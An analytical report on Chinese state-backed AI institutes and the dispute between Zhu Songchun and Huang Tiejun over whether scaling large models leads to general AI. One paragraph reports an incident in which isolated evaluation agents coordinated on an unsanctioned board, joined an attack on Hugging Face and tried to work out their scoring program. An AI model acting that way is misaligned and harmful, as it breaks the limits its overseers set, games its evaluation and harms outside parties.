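# Chinese state-backed AI institutes and scientist-advisers on how general AI arrives

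## The institutes, the scientists and their routes to officials

The Chinese state funds several research institutes that work towards general artificial intelligence (general AI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can do. Several of the scientists who run these institutes also advise the government, and they disagree about how general AI will arrive. The two who disagree most are both professors at Peking University. Zhu Songchun heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), and Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a separate organisation despite the similar name.

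Huang set out his view in an interview early in 2026, after *Nature* had published a BAAI paper. The interview appears in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. He said that researchers have had a working technical path to general AI since 2018. He thinks general AI already exists "to a certain extent" and that the job now is to explore the path fully.

Zhu spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026, and the Chinese portal NetEase (网易) carries the text as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026). He described intelligence as coming from an internal system of values that drives an agent to explore and create, and contrasted this with passively fitting a model to outside data. He also recalled that in January 2025 he had questioned the route of big data, big computing power and big models, and he took a worldwide fall in technology shares as confirmation. That inference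 is weak, because a fall in share prices shows that investors paid too much, not that the technical route is wrong. In the same speech, Zhu himself drew a comparison with the internet bubble of 1999, which burst but left behind networks that American firms used for the next twenty years.

Both sides accept that today's large models pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. Huang thinks it has become unreasonable to deny that these models are general. A 2025 feature on Zhu's work, reprinted in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, also reports that ChatGPT passes the test, but concludes that the test is too narrow and that Zhu needed a broader one. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as general AI and partly about what to build. BAAI trains large models, while BIGAI's best-known product is Tongtong, a simulated child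 that it presents as a prototype general agent.

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that large models still take a significant part of China's AI investment, but that the top state-funded institutes, like Zhu, are also exploring embodied approaches. Embodied intelligence is intelligence that a system acquires and shows by acting in a real or simulated physical world.

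### Tokens, models and scaling

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model on a very large amount of text, cut into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next.

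If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a text, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. With natural logarithms, the penalty at a position is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. Researchers call this next-token prediction, or the autoregressive method, the second name because each prediction depends on earlier tokens.

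Developers can also apply the procedure to pictures, videos or a robot's movements by cutting them into small units, or tokens, and training on those. This is a large part of why Huang regards the method as a general path.

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power. Zhu denies that scaling will lead to general AI. Huang thinks only language data is running out and that scaling can continue on other kinds of data.

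Huang told reporters in June 2026 that language models already have some generality but that world models, by which he means a machine's internal picture of how its surroundings behave, are at an early stage. He was not claiming that chatbots are complete. The technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) published the interview as *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, had announced a similar shift in January. *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026), a report on 环球网, the website of the newspaper Global Times, says he described a move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world.

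### One Chinese term, several English ones

The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can refer to two ideas that English names separately. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, suggests a machine at human level or beyond. "General-purpose AI" may mean only a model with many uses, and European Union law applies it to large models in that sense. The last four characters of the Chinese term mean "artificial intelligence". The first two, 通用, mean "in general use" or "usable for everything", and Chinese engineers also apply them to ordinary things such as general-purpose computers.

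English translations of 通用人工智能 differ. BIGAI's July 2026 brochure, *迈向通用人工智能*, gives AGI as the term's international name, and the institute's logo forms the character 通 from the letters A, G and I. But the institute's official English name uses "General Artificial Intelligence". *从基础智能到通用智能*, a 2024 Chinese journal article about large models by 缪, 王 and colleagues, also gives AGI.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that has studied this field for years, also uses inconsistent terms for general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses "general artificial intelligence (GAI)", which it defines as a hypothesised state in which computers match or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* has "General Purpose AI" in its title and AGI in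 its first sentence.

An official who writes 通用人工智能 into a plan may mean a machine with the mental range of a person, or a chatbot that many firms can use. A translator who renders the phrase as "AGI" chooses the first meaning for the reader. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls the pursuit of AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners, and the strength of that claim depends partly on what the planners meant by the phrase.

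Even scientists who agree on AGI as the translation use different standards for it. Huang says that the 1990s concept assumed self-awareness, and that by this standard AGI has not arrived, or at least that its arrival is an open question. If the word means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, he thinks it is already here. A model could meet this looser definition without meeting the one in BIGAI's brochure, which requires a general agent to perceive, reason, decide, learn, act and cooperate socially on its own, and to conform to human feelings, ethics and morals.

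### Six institutes

Writers commonly call all the institutes below state-backed. The backing ranges from a city's sponsorship to a place inside the central government's own academy.

Zhu founded BIGAI in 2020 and still heads it. He returned to China full time that September to set it up, after 28 years in the United States, where he took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and held posts at Brown, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's brochure lists the city of Beijing, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Education as sponsors. It describes the institute as a non-profit "new-type" research body, a label China uses for research organisations outside the traditional universities and academies. The institute's stated aim is to build general agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans and, beyond that, to find a unified theory of AI.

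Zhu also runs Peking University's AI institute and its school of intelligence science, and he holds a chair at Tsinghua University. He set up the special undergraduate classes in general AI that both universities have had since 2021. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University established a national key laboratory, with the science ministry's approval and Zhu as director. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* treats BIGAI and the universities' AI centres as a single organisation in practice. It reports that BIGAI's premises have room for 1,000 staff and that the institute has recruited some 30 leading scientists with American or British training.

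BIGAI has deliberately stayed out of the race to build very large language models, according to CSET. It works instead on what Zhu calls "small data, big task", the ability to do many open-ended tasks after training on little data. The brochure also advertises a group of companies in chips, robot control and touch sensing, and lists valuations or fundraising targets for some of them, so its claims are aimed at investors as well as students and officials.

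BAAI is about two years older. It was founded in late 2018, judging by its third-anniversary review, which appeared in November 2021. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund it, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of government-linked Chinese institutions that work on AI safety. Huang chairs the board, though accounts from 2024 name Zhang Hongjiang as chairman. Wang was still president when BAAI's annual conference opened on 12 June 2026, according to 郑's report from the hall, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026). In an interview, of which Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab (2025) posted an English summary, Huang said the institute's task is to do what universities cannot do and companies are reluctant to do. He has since explained that a professor who wants to build a complete system may spend a year securing the money, by which time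 the field has moved on, and that companies prefer methods somebody else has already proved. BAAI, he says, has fairly stable funding and can pursue an idea it believes in before the idea is proved.

Shanghai AI Laboratory dates from 2020, when the city announced it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The Shanghai government funds it, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports possible but unconfirmed central government funding. The laboratory aims to support China's AI industry and become a globally known source of original theories and technologies. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, died in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, for many years a researcher at IBM, had succeeded him by mid-2024.

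The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded in 1956, is by far the oldest of the six. Its state backing is also the clearest, because it is a research unit of the academy, which answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. It started with automatic control and now does basic and applied work across AI, including brain-inspired AI, which imitates the structure or learning rules of biological brains. Xu Bo directed the institute in the early 2020s.

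Peng Cheng Laboratory opened in Shenzhen in 2018 with money from the city and from Guangdong province. Some unofficial Chinese sources count it as a national laboratory, which would probably mean it receives central funding as well. It mainly provides computing power for other people's research, and in 2021 it did so for two of the most advanced Chinese models of the time. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records close links to the military, including a formal collaboration with the army's National University of Defense Technology. Gao Wen was the laboratory's director at the time of that survey.

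Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research is state-backed mainly because Tsinghua is a public university under the Ministry of Education. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded it in 2020 and became its dean. It aims to bring AI research into industry, in fields that include transport and health care.

When a city is an institute's main sponsor, the institute's leaders probably meet city officials more often than any others. Beijing's municipal science commission ranks far below the Politburo, so a scientist who deals with the commission needs another channel to reach the Politburo.

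### Five ways to reach an official

- At a Politburo study session an invited speaker lectures the Communist Party's top leaders on one subject, as Gao Wen did in 2018 when the subject was AI.
- The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which does the legislature's work between its annual sessions, also invites experts to lecture its members.
- Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body, submit policy proposals, and Zhu sits on its national committee.
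- Ministries and state-linked associations put scientists on advisory committees, such as the one on AI security that the China Cyberspace Security Association set up in October 2023 with Huang and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory as vice-chairs.
- The state can also appoint a scientist to office, for example as a minister or as the head of an agency.

The leadership chooses the speaker for a study session, so an invitation may reflect an interest the leaders already had. A CPPCC member chooses the subject of a proposal, so the proposal is good evidence of what the scientist wants but not of what anyone in government thinks. Committee seats are harder to interpret because some committees draft rules and others mainly lend prestige.

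Smaller routes to officials include a Party newspaper, where Gao has published advice on keeping AI under human control. BIGAI also says in its brochure that a safety laboratory among its platforms supplied expert input for AI legislation.

### What the record can show

The usual record of a lecture is an official summary with the speaker's name, the date and the subject. The 2018 session certainly took place, but reports of it give few details of what Gao said. Scientists' own words often survive in proposals and speeches. CSET found, for example, that when addressing state bodies Zhu had compared his project to "two bombs, one satellite", China's Mao-era nuclear weapon, missile and satellite programmes. This does not show what those bodies thought of the comparison. CSET adds that BIGAI's sponsors regard the institute as a key element in global competition, which may well be right but is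 an outside analyst's judgement of their attitude.

Policy documents give the final wording that many offices agreed on, usually without naming who suggested it. Budgets and appointments show what officials decided but not why. A city may fund an institute because its officials accept the director's theory, or because they want a famous scientist to return home.

The institutes' accounts of their own standing should be read with particular caution. BIGAI's brochure lists the March 2025 *Science* feature among the signs of recognition for its work, but the reprint on the institute's website ends with a note that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article. The feature is therefore poor evidence of how highly others rate Zhu, though it remains a good source for his views.

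None of these kinds of source directly records what an official believes. A minister who repeats a scientist's phrase in public may share the scientist's view, or may be reading a text his staff wrote.

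## Zhu Songchun's argument that larger models will not become general

Around the end of 2022, when the excitement over ChatGPT was beginning, Zhu Songchun first said that large language models would not lead to general AI. He said it again in July 2026, in an interview published by Tencent's technology news service, Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), as *中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026). His position had hardly changed by then, though the models had changed a great deal.

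His case is spread over speeches, papers and interviews. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it comes to this:

1. A general AI can do an unlimited range of tasks, sets itself tasks without instructions, and acts from values of its own.
2. Only a system with the right internal structure can do this. It needs a stable picture of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, and some means of generating goals and judging them.
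3. Large language models learn which words tend to follow which, and have no such structure.
4. More parameters, data and computing power do not give a system a structure it lacks.
5. Therefore, larger models will not become general AI.

Zhu's conclusion follows if his premises are true. His account of what general AI must be able to do is a definition, but his claims about the internal structure of large models, and about whether scaling could change it, are factual. Huang Tiejun disagrees with him on those factual claims.

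Zhu infers what large models lack mainly from how developers train them. In his July 2026 speech, also carried by the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), he called a large language model essentially a tool for matching statistical patterns, because it works with the probabilities of word sequences. He concluded that it has no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. The training method alone doesn't support that conclusion, because training rewards a model for predicting the next token but leaves open how the model does it. A model could predict the last line of a worked sum by recalling similar sums or by doing the arithmetic, and training would reward both equally. Researchers have to examine or test the trained model to find out which it does.

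Zhu argued against scaling by comparing models to animals. He told Tencent Technology that different species have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of data or training gives an animal abilities beyond the limits of its architecture. He also compared scaling to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance, which will not produce general ability in someone who has never learned to think. The point about animals is sound, since nobody expects training to teach a dog algebra, but it shows only that every architecture has some limit. Zhu's conclusion requires the stronger claim that the limit for large models lies below general AI.

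Zhu's argument also depends on what he means by scaling. Hannas and colleagues translate him as saying that "continuing to expand the parameter scale based on existing large models" cannot achieve general AI. Read literally, this rules out very little, because developers no longer rely on size alone. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards, and give models tools and memory. In the 2026 interview, Zhu criticises the mainstream route as a whole, a much bolder claim. That claim would be wrong if a system developed from today's chatbots became general after years of reinforcement learning, but his claim about parameters could still be right.

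Zhu describes the "scaling law" as the belief that general AI will emerge by itself once data, parameters and computing power are large enough. The scaling laws that researchers have measured only relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. Zhu is right that measuring this error does not show whether a model with a low enough error would have general intelligence.

### "Small data, big task"

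In 2025 Zhu spoke at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The abstract of his talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, contrasts AI that uses large data for small tasks with AI that uses small data for large tasks, the approach he says he has advocated since 2010. He counts himself among the pioneers of the big-data approach he criticises, having worked on it at Harvard, Brown and UCLA from the early 1990s. Slides from August 2022 that trace his career show AI as the sum of computing power, deep learning and big data, with the comment that this view covers only the tip of the iceberg.

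A cup near the edge of a table shows the difference. A big-data, small-task program might train on a million labelled photographs and become very good at detecting cups in new photographs, but it would do nothing else. A child who has seen two or three cups break will notice the cup and push it back without being asked. She has little data about cups, but she has to recognise the object, foresee the fall, care about the result and move her hand.

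The slogan fits the image classifiers of the 2010s better than today's large models. These models also use big data, but a single one can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, a range of work too broad to call a small task. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) concede in *The Tong Test*, which Zhu co-wrote, that large language models generalise across tasks within language.

How much data a child has used also depends on whether we count the brain's very long evolution as training. Zhu would presumably answer that evolution supplied the architecture, which is exactly what he wants engineers to supply. But a developer could similarly say that a large model's expensive training builds the machinery, after which the model can often pick up a new task from a few examples.

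### The three criteria

Zhu told Tencent Technology that AGI is not a marketing word that anyone may interpret as they like. A general AI, on his strict definition, has physical common sense and social understanding, and it must have three features:

- It can handle unlimited tasks, including ones outside any preset scenario.
- It generates its own tasks, forming goals, planning actions and adjusting to feedback.
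- Values drive its behaviour, so that it knows why it is doing something and what it should and should not do.

Peng and colleagues add causal understanding and embodiment to these. They argue that a general system must be able to do unlimited tasks because, if N tasks do not make a system general, N + 1 tasks do not either, so no finite list can define general intelligence. They also point out that people can do tasks that nobody listed in advance.

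This is the old puzzle of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never turns a non-heap into a heap, and yet heaps exist. Any cut-off number of tasks would be arbitrary, but it does not follow that a system which could do ten million varied tasks would lack anything important.

The paper also defines a task mathematically, as a pair of starting and finishing conditions:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, 2, …, k}

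Here s is a complete state of the surroundings. Each function fᵢ measures one feature of that state, such as the distance between two objects, and tᵢ is the value the feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, φ_initial contains every state of the room in which the cup is empty, and φ_target contains every state in which it is full. States that differ only in where the chairs are count as the same.

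The features of a state can be physical, such as where the keys are, or social. The social features are each agent's beliefs about such things, expressed as probabilities. Carrying the keys into the hall changes the physical state, and telling someone they are there changes a belief.

Under this definition, even a thermostat with a dial can do infinitely many tasks, because each pair of starting and target temperatures is a separate task. So "unlimited" has to mean unlimited in kind, and the formula alone does not define when two tasks differ in kind.

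The paper's examples for self-generated tasks involve a household robot, which might ignore a crying baby because nobody trained it for that situation, sweep up a hundred-dollar bill as rubbish, or hand sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them. The paper argues that rules and training examples always form a finite set, so some situation will fall outside them, while an agent that explores for itself can keep extending its experience. The scissors example supports a slightly different point, the need for good judgement, because the danger there comes from obeying an instruction. An agent could have good judgement without choosing its own tasks.

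### C, U and V

Zhu's framework for describing agents has three parts, and it treats each agent as a point in a space:

agent = (C, U, V)

C is the cognitive architecture. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu also co-wrote, describes it as the modules inside the agent's mind, each a mathematical function, and the connections between them. A module might recognise objects or predict where a moving object will go. Two agents with the same modules connected differently have different architectures.

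U stands for what Zhu calls potential functions, which represent the agent's skills. Peng and colleagues describe U as the agent's understanding of external physical and social rules. They divide ability into vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning.

V is a set of value functions, which supply motivation. In reinforcement learning, "value" already has a technical meaning: the reward a system can expect to collect from a state s if it follows a policy π, or way of choosing actions. In a simple form,

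V^π(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | s, π]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over what might happen. In a different game the rewards change and so do the values. Zhu and his co-authors want values that persist from one task to the next, such as a preference for tidiness over mess or for cooperation over competition. They arrange them in five levels, from survival at the bottom to the good of the group at the top.

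Causality connects the values to behaviour. In the paper's example, a monkey's hunger gives it the task of getting a banana. Gravity prevents it from jumping two metres, so it climbs the tree instead.

In this framework, an agent grows by moving through the space. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu told the state broadcaster CGTN that AGI is "a big mathematical space" and illustrated this with Tongtong, whose simulated world began as a tabletop of toys and is now a small town. He has also proposed the framework as a safety measure. When the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked him in 2023 how people could keep such agents in check, Zhu answered that developers could gradually widen an agent's range of abilities and values, much as engineers first keep a robot in a cage. The feature that BIGAI supported reports this exchange and his view that people will control an agent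 better if they can state its architecture explicitly.

The framework describes agents and does not exclude large language models, which have modules, connections and skills. Whether they have values is less clear, but Peng and colleagues allow that an agent can acquire values implicitly through preference learning. Developers use this method to train chatbots: people compare outputs, and the system learns which they prefer. A chatbot could therefore also be a point in the (C, U, V) space, so Zhu's argument that it is not general AI has to depend on his further claims about which architectures and values are good enough.

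### Five layers of innovation

Zhu sorts innovation in general AI into five layers: philosophy, mathematical framework, model, algorithm and execution. He told Tencent Technology that most of the industry's innovation happens in the algorithm and execution layers, and that original breakthroughs have to come from philosophy and basic theory. The (C, U, V) framework seems to be his own contribution to the mathematical layer.

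Zhu expresses his philosophy in the phrase 为机器立心, roughly "giving machines a heart", where 心 covers both heart and mind. BIGAI's brochure says that Chinese thought starts from this inner 心 and extends outwards from oneself to other people. It argues that Chinese thought is closely related to building general AI because an agent needs knowledge, values and norms of behaviour. There is nothing wrong with drawing ideas from Chinese thought, but this argument gives no reason to expect a system built on those ideas to work better than one built on others.

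The history of the field does not fit the ranking very well. Hannas and colleagues recount that the transformer, the network design behind today's large models, came from Google engineers who in 2017 wanted a better way to find patterns in sequences of text. The engineers did not need a theory of mind to produce it. Zhu could reply that this is why the transformer will not lead to general AI, but then the five layers depend on his main argument and cannot also support it.

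### Everest, the vat and the crow

In early 2024 Zhu compared the progress of large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Each day's climb brings the climber a little nearer to the moon, but he can never get there by climbing, and his equipment is useless for the flight. The comparison illustrates Zhu's view but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that general AI requires a different approach, which is the point in dispute. Someone who agreed with Huang would say that continuing to develop large models does lead to general AI.

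In his 2025 book *为机器立心*, Zhu calls large models "brains in vats". Philosophers use the phrase for an imagined brain that scientists keep alive in a tank and feed with artificial signals, so it has experiences but no contact with the real world. Zhu means that a language model can talk, but its words have no real link to the things they stand for. Peng and colleagues make the related point that fluent language captures only one aspect of thought, and that emotions, memories and perceptions may not fit into it.

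The brain-in-a-vat analogy is stronger than the mountain analogy because it identifies what is missing. A model trained only on text would learn the word "heavy" from the words around it, without ever having lifted anything. But developers now also train models on pictures and video, and let them act on computers and observe the results, so these models have some contact with a world beyond text. Zhu's own agent, Tongtong, exists in a simulation, where her experience of weight is also a set of numbers supplied by a program. If simulated experience can connect words to a world, then a system can make that connection inside a computer, and what matters is how rich and responsive its experience is.

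In the feature that BIGAI supported, Zhu compares current language models to a parrot, which mimics many words, and general AI to a crow, which pursues its own goals in the real world. The same feature calls DeepSeek's cheap training a welcome development for him. DeepSeek's success may show that a company can build a large language model for less money, but it does not support his alternative, because DeepSeek is still a large language model.

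### What the 2026 results do to the argument

Hannas and colleagues quote Zhu as saying that large models have no cognitive architecture, lack causal and mathematical reasoning, cannot be interpreted and may leak data. When he listed the gaps again for Tencent Technology in July 2026, he named stable representations of the world, causal mechanisms, goal generation and value judgement, but did not mention mathematics.

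Leaving it out was wise. The claim that large models cannot reason mathematically can no longer be defended, unless "reason" means something other than solving hard new problems. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections mean the two scores are not strictly comparable, but they cannot explain a gap of that size.

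The most relevant test of causal reasoning is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a system into small, abstract games without instructions. The system has to try actions, observe their effects, work out the goal and reach it. Its score depends partly on how efficiently it acts compared with people, who can solve all the games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% at release. Claude Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

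This is close to what Zhu said such models could not do. A player who presses a button to find out what it does is learning about cause and effect by intervening, not just noticing that two things tend to occur together. Because each game is new, the player also has little data about it. The results therefore weaken Zhu's claim that systems built on large models cannot learn causes or handle unfamiliar situations, but only for simple, artificial worlds. The games don't involve friction, liquids or anyone's feelings, so a high score does not show that a model would handle the cup at the edge of the table.

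The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's methods for managing what the model keeps in its context during a game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. The 37-point difference gives Zhu some support, because it came from changing the structure around the model and not the model itself. But that structure is far from his cognitive architecture, since engineers added it to a large model without having to start again with something else.

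The scores also do not refute his narrow claim about parameters, because they do not separate the improvement due to model size from the improvement due to reinforcement learning or better handling of memory.

Stable world models are harder to judge. To do well in ARC-AGI-3, a system must track a game's rules for as long as it plays, which requires at least a temporary model of that world. By a world model, Zhu means a more lasting representation of physical and social reality that an agent carries from one situation to the next. He predicts that without one, a model's abilities will not generalise continuously and reliably in open environments. This is one of his better claims because evidence could show it to be false. Success at abstract games and mathematics problems is only weak evidence against it, and months of dependable work by robots in ordinary homes would be stronger evidence.

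An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 bears on whether large models can have goals of their own. The company was running about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had sanctioned, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Nobody had set them that task, so it is hard to maintain that such systems only respond to instructions. Zhu could fairly answer that the agents were still serving the evaluation they had been put into, and that his criterion requires goals that arise from an agent's own values. He also requires those values to agree with human norms, which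 these agents did not respect.

Zhu is now most confident in his argument about social understanding, which he told Tencent Technology is the last barrier before general AI. By this he means grasping responsibilities and interests, guessing intentions, reading between the lines and taking part in complicated cooperation. He said that all current large models fail at it completely, which is too strong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That takes some skill in responding to what people say. But persuasion is only one social ability, and a system can be persuasive without understanding what it owes to anybody, so the study does little to refute Zhu's wider claim about responsibility and cooperation.

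Benchmark scores cannot settle other parts of his case. They do not measure whether people can interpret a model. The risk of leaking data is a real fault, but it has nothing to do with generality, since people also give away secrets. A system that fails a varied sample of tasks is not general, but passing would not prove that it can handle the unlimited tasks Zhu demands, because any sample is finite.

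The demand that a system have values of its own is the hardest to test. Suppose a robot run by a large model moves the cup away from the edge, comforts the baby and refuses to hand over the scissors. Zhu might accept that values drive it, or he might say that it is copying careful people in its training data and that the mainstream has again mistaken outward performance for inner intelligence, a complaint he makes in the 2026 interview. If he gives the second answer whatever the robot does, his claim is true by definition and no experiment could count against it.

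### Useful tools and general AI

Zhu accepts that large models help with conversation, writing and programming, but he denies that their usefulness shows this route leads to general AI. When Tencent Technology asked whether the models' value to industry and their ability to reach general AI were separate questions, he said that of course they were. He thinks agents built on large models still have to solve problems of accuracy, long-term planning, checking, cost and legal responsibility before they can do much work in real production.

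The distinction is a good one, and the industry largely shares it. The same article reports that leading Chinese AI companies generally regard large models as the most efficient tool available, not as the end point. Zhu can use the distinction to reject the common but bad argument that products with hundreds of millions of users must be on the right path. But it also works against him, because he spends much of his speech and interview on the AI bubble, and by the same reasoning commercial failure would not show that a route cannot lead to general AI.

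### How one could show that another architecture is better

Zhu's method for comparing AI agents is the Tong test, which he presented at ICLR as a set of criteria and a platform for measuring general intelligence. Peng and colleagues would place an agent in a simulated home or town, often without a stated goal, and observe which tasks it takes up and how well it does them. They would give it a separate level for each of the five abilities and for its values. Testers would generate new scenes every time so that an agent could not learn the answers in advance. Under this approach, a better architecture would reach higher levels across all these dimensions together.

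The proposal's merits are that it tests for initiative, which most benchmarks ignore, and that it would allow a system built on a large model to beat one built on Zhu's principles. The authors admit that testers could run only a finite sample of the infinitely many tasks. The test therefore cannot establish generality in Zhu's strict sense, even for his own agents. It also scores outward behaviour, as every other test does, so Zhu would have to accept that a large model had earned any high marks it received.

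If a model lacks an ability that the platform expects, such as vision, an adapter supplies it from a built-in library of other models. This would complicate a contest, because a language model entered this way would be scored partly on the quality of the adapter.

Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who has worked on general AI for decades, welcomed shared tests of this kind but said in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that they are "useful tools to play with", not definitive instruments. He thinks general intelligence, unlike temperature, is not a precisely defined quantity. If he is right, a high mark on the Tong test would persuade mainly those who already accept Zhu's definition. Others would be more impressed if an agent with Zhu's architecture, using far less data, outperformed a leading large-model agent on unfamiliar tasks chosen by people with no stake in either.

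## Other scientists' arguments, from scaling to imitating the brain

Huang Tiejun thinks the way to settle whether a technical route works is to build the system and show results, not to persuade people, and he believes large models have already passed that test. In the early 2026 interview that Geopolitechs translated, he said the priority now is engineering and scaling. Other scientists at state-backed institutes accept large models as a starting point but want to add features such as lasting memory or contact with the physical world. A few, mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would rather make AI work more like a biological brain.

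### Huang's case for prediction

Huang starts from the premise that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. An animal decides from experience whether to flee, and people infer economic trends from old figures. He thinks biological evolution gradually raised the odds of choosing correctly. Training a model to predict the next token does something similar, because each wrong guess leads to a small correction.

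Huang compares the transformer, the design behind large models, to an organism's DNA, because it provides the structure that training then shapes. Before 2018, programs commonly gave each word a fixed position in a mathematical space, close to the words it often appeared with. "Bank" had the same position in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A transformer works out how every token in a passage relates to every other, so its representation of a word depends on the words around it. Huang's example is the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, in which hints in one chapter matter dozens of chapters later. He concludes that a model predicting the next token draws on a compressed picture of all these relationships rather than just counting frequencies.

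This directly answers Zhu Songchun's charge that large models only match statistical patterns, but both Huang and Zhu describe what happens inside a model without offering evidence from inside one.

A bigger difficulty is that prediction doesn't seem to be enough for intelligence. A weather program predicts a storm but does nothing in response. An animal that flees a tiger has to expect the attack and also want to avoid being eaten. Huang has a partial reply, since actions can be tokens too. A model can learn to predict what a competent person would do next and then do it. That should produce sensible behaviour in situations similar to the examples, but Zhu doubts that it would in others.

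Huang also claims that the method works for every kind of data. His main evidence is BAAI's model Emu3, which handles text, pictures and video by next-token prediction alone. United Daily News reported that *Nature*'s editors said it performed about as well as specialised methods. Huang argues that a system needing a separate design for each kind of data could not be called general. By that standard, people might not be general either, because the brain has dedicated modules for functions such as memory and reasoning, as Hannas and colleagues point out.

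Huang also dismisses diffusion too quickly. Diffusion, the method behind many image generators, starts with random noise and removes it step by step. Huang says it cannot capture the deep connections between words, but Google showed an experimental diffusion language model in May 2025, so the method can at least produce usable text.

When the interviewer asked whether a machine that nobody understands can be general, Huang called the doubt "a typical bookish mindset". He said the Wright brothers flew before the science of flight was mature, and that people who insist on a complete theory first might still not have built AI in 300 years. He thinks principles have some use but should not be a precondition.

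The history supports him on that point, although the Wrights did measure lift carefully in a wind tunnel. It does not show that large models are the right design. Hot-air balloons also flew before anyone had a good theory of flight, but enlarging them would never have produced an aeroplane. Without a theory, an engineer can see that a machine works but has little idea how far its design can be improved.

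Huang thinks scaling will go very far, because only language data has run short. A robot needs to know whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass, and today's training data contains little about that. He would also add data from scientific experiments and measurements of molecules. He argues that scaling will not end as long as the world is infinitely complex and people can bring in deeper data about it.

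An endless supply of data would not make it worth using, however. Researchers often describe the effect of more data with a formula like this:

L(D) = L∞ + A / D^α

L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of data, and L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.1, halving the removable part of the error would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. Scaling could then continue forever in Huang's sense, while each improvement required far more data than the last. The new data would also be expensive to collect. People had already written the text on the internet for their own reasons, but there is no comparable record of how hard to grip every kind of cup.

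Huang says that BAAI's later model, Emu3.5, began to understand and predict physical and causal relations as its size, data and computing power increased, and he takes this as a sign that scaling works beyond language. He calls these abilities emergent, but Hannas and colleagues cite research which found that some earlier "emergent" abilities were artefacts of the scoring. For example, if a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time answers about 3% of the questions correctly, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time answers about 59% correctly. The score can therefore rise sharply while accuracy on each digit improves steadily. A sudden appearance alone would be poor evidence that scaling had produced a new kind of understanding, though Emu3.5's abilities may still be real.

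Under Huang's looser definition, general AI must handle a wide variety of tasks but need not be self-aware. This focus on what a system does fits his engineering outlook. In June 2026 he told Zhidongxi (智东西) that AI does not yet have consciousness in the narrow human sense, though some of its behaviour already resembles that of something conscious.

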